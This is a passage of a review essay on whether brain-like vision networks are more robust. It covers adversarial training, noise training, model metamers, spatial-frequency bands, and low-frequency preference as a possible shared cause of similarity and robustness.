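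The conference abstract *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models* reports that adversarial training made networks worse at predicting human fMRI responses in high-level visual areas, but it doesn't give the size of the drop. *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025), a later paper by two of the abstract's three authors, describes robust and ordinary networks as similarly accurate, so the drop may be small or depend on details of the analysis.

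### Training on noisy images

Robustness to noise may also make networks more human-like. In *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021) tested people and networks on objects hidden in two kinds of noise. Pixel noise changes each pixel independently. Phase-scrambled noise has the same mix of coarse and fine structure as a natural image, so it forms cloudy patches that are easier to mistake for parts of an object.

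The researchers measured noise by the share of signal in the image, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean picture. Each observer's threshold was the share at which it reached 50% accuracy, so a lower threshold means greater robustness. Twenty people had average thresholds of 0.255 for pixel noise and 0.315 for phase-scrambled noise. Eight ordinary networks needed much clearer images, with average thresholds of 0.535 and 0.446, and unlike the people, they were less robust to pixel noise than to phase-scrambled noise.

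Jang and colleagues then trained a VGG-19 on clean images and on images with both kinds of noise. It became more robust than all 20 people and, like them, coped better with pixel noise than with the other kind. The training had included both kinds over the same range of strengths, so this reversal is some evidence of human-like processing.

A stricter test compared the network with people image by image. Twenty observers watched each of 800 pictures emerge slowly from pixel noise and stopped the display when they recognised the object. The noise-trained network's recognition thresholds correlated with the observers' at 0.53. A VGG-19 given the same amount of extra training on clean images reached only 0.24, so the gain did not come from extra training on the categories. But the thresholds of two halves of the human group correlated at 0.94, so most of the human pattern remains unexplained.

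The team also scanned eight people with fMRI while they viewed 16 pictures, each without noise and with both kinds of noise. In representational similarity analysis, the noise-trained network matched the visual cortex better than the ordinary network did from the fourth layer upwards. The first three layers matched about equally well in both networks, and noise training hardly changed the first layer. If the brain gains its robustness to noise in a similar way, a network that copies only the first stage of V1 would miss most of that robustness.

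However, the choice of images makes this a weak test of general similarity to the brain. The 48 images form 1,128 pairs, of which only 120 consist of two clean pictures, so noise affects 89% of the comparisons behind the score. A network that can't recognise an elephant in noise will represent the noisy picture differently from a brain that can, and noise training corrects this failure. The higher similarity score may therefore just reflect the network's robustness. Comparing the two networks on clean images alone would show whether noise training also makes a network's representations of those images more brain-like.

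In *Noise increases the correspondence between artificial and human vision*, a commentary on the study, Thompson (2021) notes that two kinds of noise are too few to show whether people and networks generalise in the same way. Jang and colleagues did find some generalisation. Networks trained on pixel noise also handled salt-and-pepper noise better, and a noise-trained network was better at recognising vehicles in real photographs taken in bad weather.

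### The image changes that matter to a network

McNeal and Ratan Murty compared how networks respond to small image changes. They fitted linear mappings from the networks to human fMRI responses in three brain areas that respond strongly to faces, bodies and scenes. They then looked for the small image changes that would most alter the predicted responses.

If $r(x)$ is the predicted response of a set of voxels to image $x$, a small change $\delta$ alters it by approximately

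$$r(x+\delta)-r(x) \approx J\delta,$$

where the matrix $J$ contains the gradient of each voxel's predicted response. The directions of $\delta$ that produce the largest changes are the model's local coding directions.

The 14 ordinary networks in the study predicted the fMRI responses about equally well, but their most sensitive directions were almost unrelated. A perturbation that strongly changed one model's prediction had little effect on the others. Perturbations from adversarially trained networks transferred more often and also looked meaningful. Those that raised the predicted response of the face area made the picture more face-like, and those that lowered it removed facial features.

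The transfer result is weaker evidence of similarity to the brain than it may seem. All the robust networks were ResNet-50s trained with the same method, whereas the ordinary networks had many different architectures. The robust networks might share coding directions because they are similar to each other, much as they did in the comparison with monkeys. Changing a robust network's predictions also takes larger perturbations, which can more easily form a recognisable feature.

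Above all, nobody showed the altered images to people in a scanner. McNeal and Ratan Murty present their results as predictions for future experiments. Guo, Lee and colleagues' attacks on monkey neurons suggest that robustness training brings the size of a network's response to small image changes closer to the brain's, but they do not show that the network and the brain are sensitive to the same changes.

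Human choices provide a more direct test of whether the directions match. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) altered images so that a network would assign them to a chosen category, then asked people what they saw. Perturbations from robust networks moved people's answers on arbitrary starting images towards the chosen category, but those from an ordinary network had no targeted effect.

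One of the main comparisons used a budget of 30 in the $\ell_2$ norm. Spread evenly over a standard colour image, that changes every value by about 20 steps out of 255, which is enough to add visible features of another object. A cruder method could also use such a budget, so the researchers compared the perturbations with blends of two images. The robust network's perturbations moved people's answers to the chosen category more precisely than the blends did. People and robust networks therefore base their decisions on some of the same features. The experiment did not measure whether they also share the same resistance to tiny perturbations.

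### Images that look the same to a network

An adversarial perturbation reveals a difference that a network responds to and people ignore. Networks can also make the opposite mistake and ignore differences that are obvious to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for this second kind of failure. A model metamer is an artificial image that produces nearly the same activity in a chosen network layer as a natural image. To make one, the researchers started from random noise $x'$ and adjusted its pixels to minimise

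$$\frac{\|f(x')-f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|},$$

where $f$ is the layer's response and $x$ the natural image. Once the responses match, all later layers match too, so the network gives both images the same label. If people ignore the same differences as the network, they should also recognise the object in the metamer.

People mostly could not recognize the metamers from ten ordinary networks. Metamers from early layers resembled the original photographs, but those from the last layers often looked like noise, and people's accuracy fell almost to chance. Training networks on repainted images, which makes them rely more on shape, did not make the metamers easier to recognize.

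Adversarial training made the metamers much more recognisable, though still less so than natural images. Training with random perturbations of the same size gave no such benefit, so the effect depends on choosing perturbations that mislead the network. These findings are compatible with Jang and colleagues' results, because they used much stronger noise and measured a different kind of similarity.

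However, greater robustness was not enough to make a network's metamers more recognisable. Across 26 networks, robustness and recognisability correlated at 0.73, but mostly because adversarially trained networks scored higher on both. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant, even though the networks varied considerably in both.

A comparison of two versions of AlexNet supports the same conclusion. One had extra filters that blur each layer's output before the network shrinks it, and the other had the V1 front-end from VOneNet. The two were equally robust to the attacks in the study, but people recognised the metamers from the version with blurring filters much more often. The front-end modelled on V1 thus improved robustness without making the network's invariances as human-like as a simple engineering change did. Feather and colleagues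 conclude that adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable through something other than robustness itself.

### Why the results disagree

The studies disagree partly because they compared networks with different brain areas. Adversarial training improved the match with V1 in both studies that measured it, but results for V4, IT cortex and high-level human areas vary. Early areas such as V1 respond to simple local patterns, so training could improve the match there by changing which patterns a network responds to most strongly, without making its object categories more like a monkey's.

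But V4 and IT cortex gave different results even in monkeys, so the measure must matter too. A network can score well on Brain-Score's linear mappings through features that play little part in classification, whereas decision variable correlation counts only the features that best separate two categories. Adversarial training could add features that improve the Brain-Score result without making the category boundaries more monkey-like. Metamers depend instead on what a network discards. A network may contain every feature needed to predict the recorded neurons and still respond the same way to a photograph and a patch of noise.

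The result also depends on the images. Ordinary photographs may not reveal a difference that appears only when objects are hard to see, as in Jang and colleagues' fMRI experiment. Choksi and colleagues found a relation between robustness and similarity to V4 and IT cortex with synthetic images but not with natural ones. To separate these influences, researchers would need to compare matched pairs of networks on the same recordings, using several measures and both clean and distorted images.

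### How robustness training can produce a correlation

As in the invented sample of 144 models, a group of adversarially trained networks that scores higher on both measures can create a correlation even if similarity has no effect on robustness. In Kong and colleagues' study, 14 of 40 networks had robustness training. If these 14 were all equally robust, the other 26 had no robustness at all, and the robust group scored 2.5 within-group standard deviations higher on V1 predictivity, the same formula would give a correlation of

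$$r = \sqrt{\frac{0.35 \times 0.65 \times 2.5^2}{1 + 0.35 \times 0.65 \times 2.5^2}} = 0.77.$$

Kong and colleagues found this correlation. The example shows that it could arise even if similarity had no effect on robustness, but not that it did, because the real networks varied more within each group. The metamer study found a real gap of this kind between groups, and most of the correlation disappeared among networks that had all received adversarial training.

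Evidence that robustness training increases similarity is compatible with similarity also improving robustness. Adversarial training might work partly by making a network's early features more V1-like. Testing this would require changing the V1-like property directly, without adversarial training. Kong and colleagues describe one such attempt by Nassar and colleagues, who penalised networks whenever $\alpha$ differed from 1. This improved adversarial robustness on a small set of handwritten digits. But the penalty also limits how strongly a network responds to fine detail, which could improve robustness whether or not it makes the network more brain-like.

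## Reliance on coarse image structure as a shared cause

V1-like filters, blurred training images and adversarial training have little in common, but each can make a network less sensitive to fine detail. Reliance on coarse form, which is carried by low spatial frequencies, may therefore be a simpler explanation for the link between similarity and robustness. Such a network may be harder to disturb, because noise and many adversarial perturbations contain much more fine detail than natural images do. It may also score as more human-like if people recognise objects largely by their coarse form. Similarity and robustness would then rise together across networks, even if copying other properties of the visual system did little to improve robustness.

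### Why coarse features can be harder to disturb

A classifier with only two inputs shows how this could work. Let $x_1$ be a coarse feature of an image, such as an animal's outline, and $x_2$ a fine one, such as the grain of its fur. The classifier computes the score $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and answers "cat" if the score is positive. The smallest $\ell_2$ change to the features that brings the score to zero has size

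$$\frac{|s|}{\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}}.$$

Suppose that a photograph of a cat has a coarse feature of 4 and a fine feature of 0.5. With weights of (1, 8), the score is $4 + 8 \times 0.5 = 8$, and the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary is $8/\sqrt{65}$, or about 1.0. With weights of (1, 0), the score and the smallest perturbation are both 4. Both classifiers label the photograph correctly, but fooling the second takes a perturbation about four times as large. The best attack on the first classifier mostly changes the fine feature, which goes from 0.5 to −0.48, while the coarse feature falls from 4 to 3.88.

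The second classifier does worse when something damages the coarse feature. If fog lowers the coarse feature from 4 to −1 and doesn't change the fine feature, the first classifier still scores 3 and answers correctly, but the second scores −1 and fails. An attacker who can change only the coarse feature must lower it by 8 to fool the first classifier and by 4 to fool the second. If this mechanism explains the robustness of brain-like networks, they should do better on noise and unrestricted attacks, but worse on fog and on attacks limited to low frequencies.

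Ordinary training favors the use of fine detail because it helps to identify objects. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained networks on ImageNet photographs with the low frequencies removed. The remaining detail was almost invisible to people, but the networks still reached more than 50% accuracy.

### Frequency preference in brain-trained networks

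In their 2023 study of low-frequency information, Li and colleagues tested this explanation on a ResNet-18 regularised with mouse V1 similarities and a VGG-19 trained on macaque V1 responses. They found the smallest perturbation that would make each network output a particular wrong category, then calculated its half-power frequency, below which half of the perturbation's power lies.

They also made hybrid images, which combine the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another. As the cut-off frequency rises, the hybrid contains more of the first photograph. The reversal frequency is the cut-off at which a network is equally likely to choose either photograph's category. A low reversal frequency means that a little coarse structure is enough to determine the network's choice.

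| Network | Mean smallest perturbation | Half-power frequency | Reversal frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 1.34/255 | 0.442 | 0.528 |
| ResNet-18, mouse V1 | 3.09/255 | 0.316 | 0.371 |
| VGG-19, ordinary | 1.93/255 | 0.316 | 0.426 |
| VGG-19, macaque V1 | 2.64/255 | 0.306 | 0.376 |

Half-power frequencies are fractions of the pixel sampling rate, and reversal frequencies are fractions of the highest frequency the image can contain. The perturbation sizes are not comparable with those in the original mouse study, because an attack usually needs a larger change to cause a specific misclassification than to cause any misclassification.

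Training on mouse data more than doubled the smallest perturbation and clearly lowered both frequency measures. Training on macaque data had weaker effects on all three. The brain-trained networks improved most on the noise corruptions, which have the most high-frequency content.

A plausible reason for the difference between the animals is that the mouse recordings reflected much coarser structure in each photograph. Mouse V1 cells respond most strongly to about 0.04 cycles per degree of visual angle, and macaque V1 cells to about 2.43. The photographs spanned roughly 67.5 degrees for the mice and 6.7 for the monkeys, so these values correspond to 2.7 and 16.3 cycles per image.

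The macaque data helped less, although one would expect them to help more if robustness came from resemblance to human vision in general. This result fits the frequency explanation better, but the comparison between species is only suggestive because the networks, images and training losses also differed. Li and colleagues suspect that macaque V1 also encodes robust features that are not low-frequency.

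Li and colleagues tested whether reliance on low frequencies is enough by itself to make a network robust. They put a fixed filter in front of a ResNet-18 and trained the network on colour CIFAR-10 images. One version blurred each image with a Gaussian filter of standard deviation 1.5 pixels. Another kept only the 512 directions along which the training images vary most, which are mainly coarse. Neither version used brain data, but they report that this kind of preprocessing made networks more resistant to attacks and corruptions, with results comparable to more elaborate methods.

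As the blur was made stronger, accuracy on corrupted images rose at first, then fell when the blur became too strong. The blur networks formed a curve relating reversal frequency to accuracy on corrupted images. Most of the other CIFAR-10 networks in the comparison, apart from those trained specifically for corruptions, lay close to this curve. On ImageNet, reversal frequency predicted accuracy less well, and adversarially trained networks were less accurate on corrupted images than an ordinary network, even though they relied more on low frequencies.

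The mouse-trained ResNet-18, the most relevant network here, had learned from grey images, so Li and colleagues did not compare it with the blur networks. Their results show that blur can produce robustness without brain data, but they do not show whether a mouse-trained network is more robust than a blur network with the same reversal frequency.

### The band of frequencies people use

Human recognition does not simply favour the lowest frequencies. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) had 14 people and 76 networks classify grey, low-contrast photographs into 16 categories. They added noise in one narrow frequency range at a time, using seven ranges centred from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image. For each range, they estimated the amount of noise that lowered accuracy to 50%. Noise does most harm at the frequencies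 an observer depends on, so these thresholds show which frequencies those are, known as the critical band.

The human band was one octave wide. The networks' bands ranged from 2.3 to 6.0 octaves, and the widest belonged to an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Noise at frequencies above and below those people use could therefore disrupt the networks. In ten versions of ResNet-50 with increasing amounts of adversarial training, the band widened as robustness to attack increased, so the training made the networks less human-like on this measure.

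The width, centre and noise sensitivity of the band together explained 66% of the variance in robustness among the adversarially trained networks. With ten networks, three unrelated predictors would explain about a third of the variance by chance, but width and noise sensitivity were each related to robustness under a strict significance test. The more robust of these networks had wider bands, which doesn't support Subramanian and colleagues' suggestion to narrow networks' bands to make them more robust.

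The widening may come from how the band was measured. Adversarially trained networks do badly on low-contrast images even without noise. If a network starts just above 50% accuracy, a little noise at almost any frequency will push it below 50%, which makes its band look wide. Gavrikov and Keuper corrected for this by dividing each network's accuracy by its accuracy on the same low-contrast images without noise. After this correction, the adversarially trained networks among their 48 ResNet-50s had some of the narrowest bands. They report a negative correlation between band width and adversarial robustness, but their overall summary describes the opposite relation.

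*An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream* (Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues, 2026) used fMRI to test where the human band arises and whether it accounts for people's tolerance of noise. The researchers scanned ten people who viewed ten photographs with the same kinds of noise. A simple classifier matched each pattern of brain activity to the closest average pattern for the clean photographs. The researchers could then measure which noise frequencies made this decoding fail.

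The band of noise frequencies that disrupted decoding stayed about two octaves wide, centred near 19 cycles per image, from V1 to ventral temporal cortex, the last area studied in the pathway. This was close to the 1.5 octaves measured from human behaviour using the same definition of width. When noise was shown without a photograph, the range of frequencies that activated an area grew from two octaves in V1 to five in ventral temporal cortex, so noise can activate an area without disrupting recognition.

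Decoding from ventral temporal cortex tolerated eight times as much noise power as decoding from V1, although the critical band was nearly the same in both areas. Subramanian and colleagues infer that V1 selects the frequencies and later areas reduce the effect of noise within them. If they are right, a network that copies only the human frequency band would lack much of the brain's tolerance for noise.

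However, there was only one photograph for each of the ten categories, so the classifier identified a familiar picture rather than a new example of an object. fMRI may also pick up the relevant signals better in some brain areas than in others. The researchers compared each area's accuracy with its accuracy on clean photographs, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

### Blurring the test images

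Wolff and colleagues tested whether removing fine detail can make an existing network more human-like. They started from Imagen, the image generator that had the highest published error consistency with people. Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels before classifying it, which removes high frequencies. This was a possible alternative to other researchers' suggestion that learning to generate images had made Imagen human-like.

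Wolff and colleagues shrank the test images in the same way for OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a network that does not generate images, and then enlarged them again. In another condition they blurred the images with a Gaussian filter of standard deviation 2.5 pixels. They did not retrain the network.

| Observer | Error consistency | Shape bias | Accuracy on the 17 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, original images | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
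| OpenCLIP, shrunken images | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Blurring raised OpenCLIP's error consistency with people above Imagen's and closed half the gap between Imagen's score and the agreement between two people. Moderate blur also increased error consistency in most of the other networks tested. A filter trained to maximise error consistency also kept mainly low frequencies. Error consistency reached 0.38 with this filter, but the researchers trained and tested it on the same images, so this is an optimistic estimate.

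As the network became more similar to people, its accuracy under distribution shift fell by six percentage points. This drop may explain part of the gain in similarity, because it brought the network's accuracy down to people's and so raised the maximum possible error consistency. For a person with an accuracy of 0.72, the maximum is 0.84 with a network at 0.78 and 1 with a network at 0.72. That is an increase of about a fifth, whereas the measured consistency rose by about a third.

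The calculation is rough because the benchmark averages over many conditions with different accuracies. But high-pass filters, which remove coarse structure, also lowered accuracy and gave low error consistency. Blurring therefore seems to make the network's errors more like people's, as well as more frequent.

This result counts against the idea that relying on coarse structure always raises similarity and robustness together. A small network trained on CIFAR-10 may depend on fine detail that noise easily destroys, so blur can help it. OpenCLIP already handled most distortions well, and blur removed information it could use. Blur could therefore make similarity and robustness correlate positively among weak networks and negatively among strong ones. Wolff and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks or similarity to brain recordings, so their result applies only to behaviour.

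### Fog, blur and low-frequency attacks

The two-feature example implied that a network relying on coarse structure would be less accurate in fog. Yin and colleagues tested this by putting filters in front of a ResNet-50 and training it on ImageNet. A low-pass filter removed high frequencies, and a high-pass filter removed low ones. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with an ordinary network. The last column gives the corresponding changes for VOneNet in Machiraju and colleagues' comparison.

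| Corruption | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter | VOneNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | +18.1 | −7.3 | +7.4 |
| Pixelation | +9.6 | −5.9 | +12.8 |
| Impulse noise | +5.3 | −4.7 | +3.9 |
| JPEG compression | −9.4 | −2.4 | +4.6 |
| Contrast | −9.8 | +4.6 | −8.5 |
| Fog | −16.8 | +7.4 | −13.0 |

VOneNet's gains and losses match those of the low-pass filter on every corruption in the table except JPEG compression. Only the general pattern is comparable, because the two studies used different baselines and slightly different versions of the corrupted images. This pattern suggests that much of VOneNet's effect on these corruptions comes from a shift towards coarse structure rather than from the finer details of its V1 model.

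Low-frequency noise gives the same result. Yin and colleagues added fixed-strength noise to CIFAR-10 images at only the lowest frequencies. An ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as either an adversarially trained network or one trained on images with Gaussian noise. With high-frequency noise, the ordinary network did much worse than both.

Frequency does not fully describe a corruption, however. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average frequency content as fog. The network became more resistant to low-frequency noise, but its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) explains that the noise used in this kind of training destroys the statistics of natural images. Fog also has a spatial structure that the noise lacked. Training with AutoAugment,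 a varied set of image changes, improved accuracy both in fog and on most high-frequency corruptions, so networks do not have to give up one kind of robustness to gain the other.

Jain and colleagues' VICReg training with brain data modestly improved accuracy on contrast, fog and frost, which Li and colleagues classify as low-frequency corruptions. A simple preference for low frequencies would not predict these gains, which suggests that a low-pass filter does not explain every benefit of brain data.

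Attackers can also avoid high frequencies. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) reports that a search limited to 1/64 of the original dimensions, all at low frequencies, still finds adversarial perturbations close to the smallest possible. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) found that adversarially trained ImageNet networks were roughly as vulnerable as ordinary ones to low-frequency attacks, though not to unrestricted attacks. The paper's example images use perturbation budgets of 16/255 and 32/255, well above the usual 4/255, so adversarial training may retain more of its advantage against smaller changes.

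These attacks support the proposed mechanism, since the defended networks lost their advantage when the attacker did not change fine detail. They also show why blur is a poor general defence. Yin and colleagues point out that an ordinary network is fragile at almost every frequency, so an attacker can still make many damaging changes after blur removes the high frequencies.

### What shuffling removes

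In Safarani and colleagues' study, shuffling the macaque V1 responses removed the entire gain in robustness to corruptions. This seems at first to count against the frequency explanation, because if any second training target made a network rely on coarse structure, the shuffled responses should have helped too.

But a network can learn to prefer low frequencies from the pairing of images with V1 responses. If V1 responds similarly to two photographs that share a coarse layout but differ in fine detail, matching those responses teaches the network to ignore the detail. Shuffling removes everything the network could learn from the pairing, including this preference, so the benefit should disappear whether it came from low frequencies or from some other feature of V1.

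Attias and colleagues' pixel targets are more informative because they preserve which photographs look alike without using brain data. Natural images have most of their power at low frequencies, so coarse structure largely determines how similar their pixels are. Thresholded pixel similarities made networks about as robust as targets from mouse V1 did, as the frequency explanation predicts. Unthresholded similarities worked less well, and the explanation does not obviously account for this.

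Measuring reversal frequencies in networks trained on real and shuffled responses would help test the frequency explanation. If only the real responses lowered the reversal frequency, the result would be consistent with that explanation. If both lowered it equally but only the real ones improved robustness, something else in the recordings would have to explain the improvement. Li and colleagues' main analysis did not include networks trained on shuffled responses.

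### Confounder or mediator

One could reply that the human visual system also favours certain frequencies, so a network that acquires this preference has become more brain-like in a way that matters. Wolff and colleagues offer some support for this. Their best blur filter closely matched human contrast sensitivity (how well people detect patterns of different frequencies) for images shown for 200 milliseconds. Using the human sensitivity curve itself as the filter gave an error consistency of 0.365, almost the same as with the best blur.

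The reply depends on the difference between a confounder and a mediator. A confounder is a separate cause of both similarity and robustness. A mediator lies on the path from one to the other. Reliance on coarse structure could be either:

- As a confounder, it comes from something such as adversarial training or altered training images, and then raises both the similarity score and robustness.
- As a mediator, it comes from making the network more like the visual system, and then makes the network more robust.

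Adjusting for frequency preference across published models cannot show whether the preference is a confounder or a mediator, because the correlation between similarity and robustness would shrink in either case. How each network acquired its preference is better evidence. Most published models have never been trained on brain data, so in surveys such as Hoak and colleagues', the preference is more plausibly a confounder. In the mouse experiment, adding brain data changed the network's frequency preference, which makes the preference a candidate mediator.

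The reply also requires the preference to resemble the human one. People's recognition band is centred near 19 cycles per image, and macaque V1 cells in the regularisation experiment preferred about 16. Mouse V1 cells preferred fewer than 3, yet the mouse data gave the larger gain in adversarial robustness. A network can evidently become more robust by relying on coarser structure than people do. These figures come from different measurements and image sizes, but those differences can't easily explain a gap as wide as that between 3 and 19.

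Even if brain training improves robustness by changing a network's frequency preference, an engineer may be able to produce the same preference with a blur filter and no recordings. The practical value of the recordings therefore depends on how much more robust a brain-trained network is than a blur network with the same frequency preference. Mouse training raised the mean smallest perturbation from 1.34/255 to 3.09/255, a gain of 1.75/255. Suppose, for illustration, that a blur network trained on the same grey images and matched to the mouse-trained network's reversal frequency reached 2.70/255. Frequency preference would then account for up to 1.36/1.75, or 78%, of the gain, and on this comparison, other information in the mouse recordings could account for at most the remaining 22%.
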